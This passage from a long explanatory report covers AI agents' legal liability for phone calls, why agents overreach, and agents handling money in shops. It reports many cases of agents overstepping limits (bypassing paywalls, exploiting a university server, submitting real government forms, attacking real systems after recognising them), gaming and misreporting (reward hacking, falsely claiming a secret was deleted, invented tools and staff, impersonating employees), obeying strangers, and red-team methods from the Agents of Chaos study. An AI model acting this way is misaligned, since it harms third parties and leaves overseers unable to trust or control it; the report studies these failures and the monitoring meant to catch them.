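| An assistant phones all of a user's contacts because its provider designed it to | The agent provider | The agent provider |
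| An OpenClaw agent on a home computer phones a stranger unasked | The model | Unsettled, but probably the owner |

The business in the second row is the deployer. It chose the list and the purpose, so it cannot easily claim that the provider made the call. The 2015 test may also apply to a business that hires a call centre to run the agent, and the FCC has said that sellers can be liable for telemarketers who act on their behalf.

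The test is hard to apply to the last row because neither the owner nor the OpenClaw project decided to make that call. The project supplied the code but operates no calling service. The owner connected a phone account and left the agent running, and the owner's computer physically placed the call using the owner's credentials, so the owner is the more natural choice under the first question. An owner could respond that Glide's users also had the app on their phones and did not become callers. The answer may depend on how much the owner configured. Someone who gave the agent a list of contacts and told it to "keep in touch" is much closer to a TextMe user than someone who only asked for a news digest is.

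For hosted agents, the dispute is likely to be about what the provider knew. *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency* (Kriplani, 2025), a vulnerability note from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that attackers with little skill could use Retell AI's voice agents to make fake calls in bulk. It advised developers to require human approval for high-volume tasks. The centre had notified Retell and four other companies and received no statement from any of them. The note does not report an actual calling campaign, and a general warning does not prove that a provider knew about a particular client's calls. It would still make it harder for the provider to claim that the calls were unforeseeable.

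A phone company that carries an agent's call does not usually count as the caller. The FCC has long treated carriers as liable under the TCPA only if they are highly involved in unlawful calls, or have actual notice of them and fail to act. Carriers also have separate duties, including verifying who their customers are. Lingo Telecom, which carried the fake Biden calls, agreed to pay $1 million to settle the FCC's case over caller-ID authentication. The FCC separately fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the calls, $6 million for using a false caller ID. Authentication would not have identified the voice as AI because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, the system reviews only a call's routing data.

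### What 10,000 calls could cost

A person who receives an unlawful artificial-voice call can sue for their actual loss or $500, whichever is greater. If the caller broke the law "willfully or knowingly", the court may raise the award to as much as three times that amount. For 10,000 calls without consent, one to each person:

Ordinary violations: 10,000 × $500 = $5 million

Wilful or knowing violations: 10,000 × $1,500 = up to $15 million

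The caller owes $500 per call even if it was not careless, so it is no defence that the agent misread a sensible instruction. Good records of consent help more, because courts generally expect the caller to prove consent. If nine out of ten people had agreed to be called, the remaining 1,000 calls would still cost $500,000.

An agent can run up this bill quickly. At two minutes a call, 10,000 calls take about 14 days on one phone line, but only 3 hours and 20 minutes on 100 lines at once. By contrast, a home user whose agent makes one unwanted call risks $500, which is rarely worth a lawsuit unless many recipients can join in a class action.

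Wilfulness is harder to assess when an agent has exceeded its instructions. Courts disagree about whether a caller must know that the call is unlawful or only that they are making it. An owner who slept through the first night's calls knew neither at the time. If they read the log the next morning and left the agent running, they would have trouble claiming the same ignorance about calls made the second night.

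These private suits matter partly because government fines often go unpaid. The FCC cannot sue to collect them itself, so it must refer cases to the Justice Department. The Congressional Research Service reports that the department actively pursued collection in two of nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023.

### Texts, emails and other messages

Written messages are less tightly regulated because they contain no voice. An automated text needs consent under the same part of the TCPA only if the sender uses an autodialler, which the Supreme Court read narrowly in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) to mean equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. An agent that works through its owner's contacts does not normally use one, so messages like those that Chris Boyd's OpenClaw agent sent to random contacts probably don't need consent under that provision. Marketing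 texts to numbers on the national do-not-call list can still break other rules.

The federal CAN-SPAM Act requires commercial emails to have accurate sender information and a way to unsubscribe, but it does not require prior consent or disclosure of AI. California prohibits using a bot online with the intent to mislead a person about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of a message and encourage a sale or influence a vote. Failing to mention AI, as Bengt did, may not be enough to show that intent.

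### Disclosure in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, clearly and no later than the start of the first interaction. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in that situation. This exception is difficult to apply. Vadim recognised the bot, but a better voice might have fooled him, and a provider cannot know in advance who will pick up.

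The duty falls on the provider, so a company that sells a phone agent cannot leave disclosure entirely to its customers' instructions. The Act exempts much free and open-source software, but not from Article 50. The developers of a project like OpenClaw could therefore have to build in a disclosure, although they might argue that they supply a general tool and that owners decide whether to connect it to a phone. People who use an agent for purely personal purposes are exempt from deployers' duties. Businesses that use a cloned voice must also disclose that the audio is artificial if it could pass for a real person's. A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

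The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires the recipient's prior consent for marketing calls made by automated systems without human intervention, and disclosure does not replace that consent.

### Recording the call

A phone agent often keeps a recording or transcript, which its owner needs in order to check what the agent agreed to. US federal law generally allows recording if one party to the call consents, but about a dozen states require everyone's consent, at least for confidential conversations. California lets people sue for $5,000 per violation, ten times the basic TCPA award. It is less clear how these laws apply to an agent that converts speech to text and saves no audio. It is safest for the agent to say at the start that it is an AI and is recording, and to end the call if the other person objects.

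The company that supplies the speech model may also count as an outsider listening in. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon alleged that Google's call-centre AI eavesdropped on them. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case in February 2025, reasoning that Google was able to use the conversations for its own purposes, whether or not it did. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. The same claim could be made about a phone agent built on another company's speech service. The agent's owner may have agreed to that company's terms, but that would not count as consent from the other person on the call.

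## Why do agents with API and web access do more than they were asked?

An agent with API keys and a web browser can submit forms, delete files and enter systems its owner never mentioned. It may overreach for at least four reasons: its instructions leave something out, it works around an obstacle instead of asking, it obeys someone other than its owner, or it is wrong about where it is or what an action will do. These causes often combine, but they need different remedies. Better instructions, for example, do little to stop an agent from obeying a stranger.

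### Gaps in the instructions

Anthropic's list of forbidden actions did not cover the false murder tip in Philadelphia. Lior argues in PhillyVoice that the model treated the list as the full boundary of acceptable behaviour. She wants companies to also tell agents what they may do. That would help, but a permission can be too broad. A model allowed to "fill in and submit forms" could have sent the same tip.

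Many of the cases in Anthropic's October 2026 report began with an unclear or impossible task, according to Southern. The model then has to guess what the user would accept or, if the task can't be done, choose between stopping and finding another way.

### Obstacles

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in that report to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. In one test, an unreleased research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to open, or the model closed it by accident, so the model went to the real government website and submitted the form there. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* says this happened several times in the same evaluation. A person doing the exercise would probably have reported that the practice form was broken.

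The State Department separately confirmed that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through its public website. The department processed none of them because they were all incomplete, a spokesman said in NDTV Profit. Anthropic did not name the agency that received the real form in the practice test, so the visa applications may or may not be part of that case. Two reports agree that one application was submitted in May 2026 but disagree about the other 19. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates them to August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026. The White House says that in late September 2026 Anthropic discovered the incidents it disclosed. The company therefore took about 13 months to find most of the applications if PJ Media's dates are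 right, or less than two months if HuffPost Greece's are.

In other cases the obstacle was a fee or a technical restriction. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had to work out where a photograph was taken and tried to use a local government's property map. It could not click through the page, so it took access tokens that the site sends to every browser and used them to query the map's server directly. Outside testing, while an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for work, the model got data from a state agency without paying the required fee, again with a token that the site gives to any visitor. This may be the case that Anthropic described on 25 October, when it said Claude had bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's aggregate voter counts without human authorisation. It also said Claude had not entered the voter registration system or changed or pulled any voting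 records, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026).

The agency wanted to be paid, and no human had approved avoiding the charge, though a user might admire such a shortcut because the websites had handed out the tokens themselves. Another case is harder to excuse. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a security flaw in the university's server and used it to run the calculation there, although the university had offered the public only the use of the tool.

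One explanation for this persistence is how models are trained. They learn many tasks by trial and error and are rewarded for success, but a badly built exercise may reward a shortcut as much as the intended solution. Researchers call taking such shortcuts reward hacking. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed the training exercises it was using in April 2026 and found reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings in more than 10% of them. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 real exercises that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, that model tried to escape its test environment, attack other companies' systems and alter its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models misbehaved to a similar degree.

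The experiment supports the claim that rewarding a model for shortcuts can teach it to take harmful ones. It does not show that rewarded shortcuts caused the visa applications or the university case, because faulty exercises made up a much larger share of the experimental model's training than of a normal model's. Anthropic says that reward hacking is not the only possible cause. It also cautions that a model's own explanations can't reliably establish its motives, according to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026).

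Agents sometimes overreach even when they face no obstacle. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which some agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. The test conditions were far from ordinary, because the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and some of its prompts were faulty.

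### Orders from people who are not the owner

A model receives messages from both its owner and strangers as text. Unless the software checks who sent them, the model has to infer whose instructions to follow. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this. Over two weeks, twenty invited AI researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents, four running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

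Each agent ran around the clock on its own rented virtual machine, with 20 gigabytes of storage, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit the files containing their own instructions. They had no access to anyone's personal computer, which made this setup safer than an ordinary home installation. Each agent's owner controlled its settings, but other people could write to it by email or Discord.

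In the best-known case, Shapira asked an agent called Ash, which she did not own, to keep a fictional password secret, and Ash agreed. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting individual emails, so it looked for alternatives and eventually offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. Shapira approved, and approved again when Ash checked with her. Ash then wiped the setup and lost access to its mail.

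Ash also reported that the secret was gone, but it had deleted only the email setup on its own machine. The owner could still see the email on the mail company's website, and he had to reinstall the mail software by hand. The next day he told Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it, and it announced on Moltbook, the social network for agents, that the secret existed.

Shapira and colleagues read the episode as a failure of common sense and proportion, since Ash could have suggested changing the password. Just as important, Ash asked the wrong person for confirmation. Safety advice usually recommends asking before doing something drastic, but this protects the owner only if the agent asks the owner. Ash asked the stranger who wanted the deletion instead of the owner who would lose his mail.

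Other researchers got agents to run commands, transfer files and disclose private mail. One complained to Ash about lost emails, blamed it for a breach of privacy and said time was running out. He then asked for a list of messages in a particular format. Ash returned the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine unrelated ones. Claude-based agents also carried out most requests from non-owners that did not look harmful, even when the requests had no clear purpose. One of these agents, Doug, became suspicious when a researcher asked to meet its owner. It refused to arrange the meeting but disclosed the owner's private email address.

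A third agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of an invented owner whose emails contained a social security number, a bank account number and medical details. It refused a direct request for the social security number, but when the researcher asked for the emails themselves, it sent them with the social security number and bank details included. It had apparently treated the social security number as sensitive only when someone asked for it specifically. A rule against revealing such numbers would have failed here unless the software also searched outgoing text for them.

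The eleven main case studies also cover impersonation of an owner, agents that used up computing resources, and unsafe habits that spread from one agent to another. The agents often obeyed strangers, but five further case studies record attempts that failed. For example, the agents refused to help forge an email's sender and did not hand over their configuration files.

The study's design can show that these failures are possible, but not how often they happen. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their method to penetration testing, in which one successful break-in proves a weakness. The participants were skilled and had permission to be hostile. The agents had almost no restrictions on their tools and ran on an early, faulty version of OpenClaw that the team upgraded partway through. The study is also a poor basis for comparing Claude with Kimi, because researchers tried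 different tricks on different agents.

The agents showed little of the initiative described in Alex Finn's story about a phone line set up overnight. Humans prompted most of their actions, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even after an owner had told them to act on their own. Faulty timers may partly explain this. An agent that waits for instructions may still be unsafe if it accepts them from anyone who writes to it.

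### Mistakes about where the agent is and what an action does

Ash misjudged the effect of its action when it falsely reported that the secret was gone. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same kind of mistake several times when it submitted a form that Anthropic had told it only to fill in. A clearer instruction would not have helped much, since the existing one already covered this.

Agents' mistakes about where they are running have led to more serious outcomes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into fictional targets and retrieve hidden information. The company told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They were actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. In six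 runs, three models got into the real systems of three organisations. The prompt also set no limit on where to look, which made the problem worse.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real and unacceptable attack if this were the real internet. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. An unreleased research model stopped once it found that a machine it had entered was unrelated to the exercise.

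The Mythos 5 run involved every kind of access this report covers. The model needed an account to publish a piece of software, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways of getting money for the number and failed. The lack of money slowed it down, but it then found an email provider that didn't require a phone number. Its harmful software ran on 15 real systems before the public software library removed it.

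In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour fits what people intend. By 31 August it also saw possible faults in the models themselves: motivated reasoning (interpreting contrary evidence to fit an existing belief) and recklessness in pursuit of a goal. The later account fits the evidence better, because a false statement in the prompt can explain why a model started an attack, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the target was real.

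On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search of the transcripts had missed, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The company then extended its review to 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company picked out 9.2 million of them for closer examination. Anthropic has also signed an initial eight-week agreement with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation with access to transcripts and staff.

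When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that July, by contrast, they first had to escape an isolated test environment that no one had left open by mistake. OpenAI has also reported unplanned contact between its agents and the websites of US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

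### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches Claude bypassing safeguards. Before October, the cutoff applied only to cybersecurity tests and some other high-risk ones. The company has dropped some public tests and moved others offline. It is also repairing or removing training exercises that reward models for getting around restrictions, and extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

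Another safeguard checks actions before they take effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones, which flags attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic later tried its newer blocking tools on the cases in the October report, and they stopped every one. This is encouraging but only a weak test, because the company already knew about those cases and the next workaround may look different.

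Moving tests offline protects outsiders but makes the tests somewhat less realistic. A model that behaves well on a copy of a website may behave differently on a live one with errors, fees and broken pages, where many of these cases began. Southern notes that public web-search benchmarks, which developers use to compare models, run on the live internet by default, so the risk extends to other companies' tests. The October report announced no change to web access in Anthropic's customer products.

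### How common is it?

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the broadest public list of such cases, covers 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR's own evaluations produced 18 of them, and companies shared two anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, which METR searched with the help of a language model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the same total, so METR had apparently not yet added the Hugging Face attack.

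METR (2026) scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, and for deceptiveness, meaning the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier, although seven of the incidents come from a document Anthropic published about that model. Twenty-five incidents involve both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

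The word "knowingly" excludes much of what can go wrong. Haiku's mistaken submission would not count, and the Philadelphia tip probably would not either. An agent that naively gives its owner's emails to a stranger goes against the owner's wishes, but not deliberately. The scores also measure how hard an incident was to catch, not how much it harmed third parties.

The catalogue cannot show how often agents overreach, because nobody has counted the tasks they completed without incident. METR found more than 100 solutions that it considered cheating in its own evaluations, but included only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's documents and three from OpenAI's. This difference reflects how much each company publishes more than whose agents behave worse. METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies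 missed or did not report.

In Anthropic's July review, six of 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500. That rate is a minimum, because the search missed the fourth incident, and it applies only to cybersecurity tests in which the model could have reached the internet. The models had been told to attack something and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, so nobody can use the rate to estimate the chance that a home user's agent will misuse a password.

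Laboratory tests produce complete records, and researchers can repeat them with one thing changed, as Anthropic did in its experiment with 80 training exercises. This isolates a cause better than ordinary use ever could. Reports from ordinary use, such as those of the flood of messages that Chris Boyd's agent sent, show what happens with real owners, real accounts and everyday errands, but they reach the public only if someone notices a problem and decides to talk about it. The October report falls partly between these two kinds of evidence. Mythos 5 avoided the state agency's fee during a researcher's normal work, and Lior writes that several of the incidents occurred in ordinary use of Haiku 4.5.

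## What do agents do when they control real money?

Mythos 5 lost time in its break-in because it could not pay for a phone number. Other agents have had budgets from the start, mostly for running small shops. Much of the public evidence about them comes from Andon Labs, the San Francisco company behind Bengt. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, want to learn what agents can and can't handle, and they use the results to improve their tests of AI models. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in their San Francisco shop beyond marketing. Both views may be right, and because funny mistakes attract attention, the published cases may be odder than the agents' usual behavior.

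### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The agent looked up products with a search engine, ordered them from wholesalers by email, and told a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies and supplied the figures used to calculate how much customers bought. The agent received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but could keep notes. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

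Each model played five times, and one human volunteer played once, for five hours. The score was net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

| Player | Average final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Sonnet's average was more than two and a half times the human's score, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. Much of the gain was unsold stock. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash. In its best run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage.

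Most failures began when an agent read the expected delivery date in a wholesaler's email and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. The second agent couldn't find them, and the first then tried to solve a problem that waiting a few hours would have fixed. Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents failed because their memory had filled up, but found almost no correlation between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped. GPT-4o mini did worse when they gave it a larger memory.

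In Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, this mistake led it to report a crime to the FBI. The model could not stock the machine, wrongly assumed that ten days without sales would end the business, and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, Sonnet treated the charges as theft and emailed the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the software prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could handle the matter. By its own count it had lost $24, or 12 days of fees, and it still had $476, enough for another 238 days.

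The business was simulated, so the email reached nobody. BGR's story about a vending machine in Anthropic's offices also involves a $2 fee and an email to the FBI, so it may retell this run or a similar simulation. Neither of Anthropic's two reports on its office shop mentions the FBI.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and wrongly concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed him every day with shorter and shorter deadlines, and eventually demanded that he pay $30,926.50 within one second over an order worth $272.50.

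Andon Labs has since made the test harder. In Vending-Bench 2, agents run the business for a full simulated year and deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Epoch AI reports that the main score is still an average of five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* says the score is now the final bank balance, so unsold stock no longer counts. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, and the best models of late 2025 fell well short. Claude Opus 4.7 later took the lead, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

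Newer models do not always run a shop better or more honestly. Claude Fable 5 underperformed and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs, according to Distill Intelligence, which tracks the company's announcements. The cartels presumably formed in the Arena version of the test, where several agents compete, each running one vending machine (*AutoVend*, 2026). Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) also mentions a vending simulation in which the agent promised customers refunds and never paid them. Both tactics can raise an agent's bank balance, so a high score may partly reflect conduct that would get a real business sued.

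### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop for about a month. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. It could also send emails, but they went only to Andon Labs, which restocked the shop for an hourly fee and posed as the wholesaler without telling the model.

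Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful substances, but it lost money. Its largest loss came from tungsten cubes, which an employee had requested as a joke. Other employees wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It also missed easy profits, as when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. The six cans sell online for $15.

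Claudius gave discount codes to customers who asked for them, lowered prices after quoting them and gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense in a shop whose customers were nearly all staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

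Claudius also made things up. For a time it told customers to pay into a nonexistent account on the payment app Venmo, so their money could have gone to a stranger or failed to arrive. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist and claimed to have signed a contract at the Simpsons' home address. The next day it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

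By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025). One agent running on GPT-5 falsely claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, described it in detail, and repeated the claim when an employee challenged it. Another, running on a smaller OpenAI model, invented a four-person pricing team and named its members.

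The most expensive case was a "happy hour" run by Claude Sonnet 4, which sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck and $50 units of store credit. One customer ordered a thousand of the credits, worth $50,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 price out of the new credit. He paid nothing, but the agent later reported his $1,000 to Andon Labs as a major cash injection. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000. The loss was mostly on paper, because customers held promises rather than cash and the agent cancelled the happy-hour orders after someone questioned the finances.

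### An agent to supervise the agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The shop expanded to New York and London. Claudius got a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. It could also request payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person made every purchase.

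Anthropic also made a second agent, Seymour Cash, Claudius's chief executive. Seymour Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. After Anthropic introduced it, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, so the supervision appears to have worked.

But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it refused more than 100. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which gives up the whole price rather than part of it. Some of the generosity had therefore moved from discounts to refunds and credits. The drop in discounts can't all be credited to Cash either, because Anthropic was improving the instructions and tools over the same period and employees were growing tired of haggling.

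The shop began to make money, though Anthropic thought it may have done so despite the agent acting as its chief executive. That agent ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, the agent it supervised, so it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Some nights the two exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Fixed procedures helped more than the supervisor did. Anthropic instructed Claudius to research the price and delivery time of each new product before quoting them, which made its quotes higher and its waiting times longer, but also more realistic.

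Neither agent noticed when a commitment was illegal. An employee proposed fixing a January price for onions, and Cash drafted a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the price rose, the shop would pay the difference, with no maximum. At $1.30 a pound, the difference would have been $260. Another employee stopped the deal by pointing out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

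The agent fared worse with customers outside the company. Anthropic lent the set-up to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters bankrupted the agent by manipulating it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Luna's shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its only financial instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit, according to SFist (2026). Unless the card also has a limit, a budget set this way holds only if the model tracks its spending correctly and follows the instruction.

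The AI agent Luna chose a shop's concept, stock and prices, hired its staff and commissioned a mural, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, which cites the company's blog. Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day and at first left the shop short of staff on busy weekends. It also bought far too many scented candles, the mistake in the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

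Early on, the shop had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises Bloomberg. Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. Rent alone is about $250 a day. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders called this unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. According to Slashdot, a visitor from the news site SFGate found no customers in the shop in September, and it was still losing money.

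Luna managed staff as well as stock, although Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). If Luna cancels a shift, humans at the company sort out the wages. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. Many human managers would also have dismissed someone with that record. The forgotten policy is more troubling, because a manager that does not remember its rules cannot apply them consistently, and employees cannot know when the rules will be enforced.

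### Mona's café in Stockholm

The same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent named Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. The company says Mona secured permits, designed the menu, found suppliers and recruited the baristas (Euronews, 2026). It started with a budget of more than $21,000, according to PC Gamer.

The café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,659, in its first two weeks. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* treats this as a success and describes two deals that Mona negotiated. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, or $3.17 each, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. These sales don't show that the café made a profit. When the Associated Press (2026) reported on it in May, the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods and had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

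At least $16,000 of the budget was therefore gone within a few weeks. PYMNTS mentions a $13,000 deposit, which would explain most of that if it came out of Mona's budget, and Mona might get it back. ZenML later put Gemini's losses at $6,000 and says a GPT model replaced it. The $16,000 and $6,000 figures are compatible if the café still had the deposit or other assets, but neither ZenML nor the Associated Press gives full accounts.

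Each of Mona's purchasing errors cost little. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff said they would probably explode. It bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, along with 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. The baristas displayed such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 on delivery. It either ordered too much bread or forgot to order any, and the café had no sandwiches on the days it forgot.

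Some of these mistakes cut into the staff's time off. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at 5 a.m., so a barista had to come in on his day off. Mona also often messaged the baristas outside working hours.

In emails to the alcohol licensing department, Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. The company told it to stop, but it did so again under another employee's name. When it applied for an outdoor seating permit, it sent the police a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned the application for revision. Willison (2026), quoting Andon Labs' post, reports that Mona also often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its orders.

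Willison considers it unethical to take time from people who never agreed to join an experiment, and wants a human to approve actions that affect outsiders. Judging these shops by their finances misses this lost time, because the hours that officials and suppliers spent on Mona's errors cost the café nothing. Andon Labs can reasonably reply that it found these problems while watching closely, before less careful businesses run into them. That supports running the café, but not letting its emails go out unchecked after the first impersonation.

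### Purchases and bills at home

An ordinary user can lose money by giving an agent a single errand. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, to find cheap eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen through Instacart, a grocery delivery service, for about $31 including fees. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before making a purchase, but Fowler had not approved this one. The loss was small, but the failure was more basic than Mona's because Fowler had asked only for a search.

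An agent can also run up a token bill without buying anything. Benjamin De Kraker, who previously worked at the AI company xAI, wrote in early 2026 that OpenClaw had cost him almost $20 overnight after he asked it to remind him to buy milk. Every half hour, a timer started the agent, which sent the model about 120,000 tokens to check the time. At about $0.75 a check, 25 checks cost $18.75. De Kraker is the only source for these figures, though they are consistent with OpenClaw's default timer. At that price, an agent running all day would make 48 checks, and the checks alone would cost $36 a day, or more than $1,000 a month. Vending-Bench 2 accounts for token costs by charging the agent $100 for every million tokens it writes.

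### Which losses a spending cap prevents

The table assumes a cap on total spending that the model cannot exceed.

| Kind of loss | Cases | Would a cap have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong purchase within the budget | Luna's candles, Mona's eggs, Operator's grocery order | No |
| Spending beyond the limit | Happy-hour orders that would have cost about $493,000 to fill | Yes, but the customers would still have expected their goods |
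| Money given away under persuasion | Claudius's discounts, the $50,000 of store credit | Mostly no |
| Many small charges | Mona's ten deliveries, De Kraker's overnight bill | Only if the total cap was very low |
| Commitments that outlast the budget | Luna's lease and wages, Mona's 300 prepaid coffees | No |

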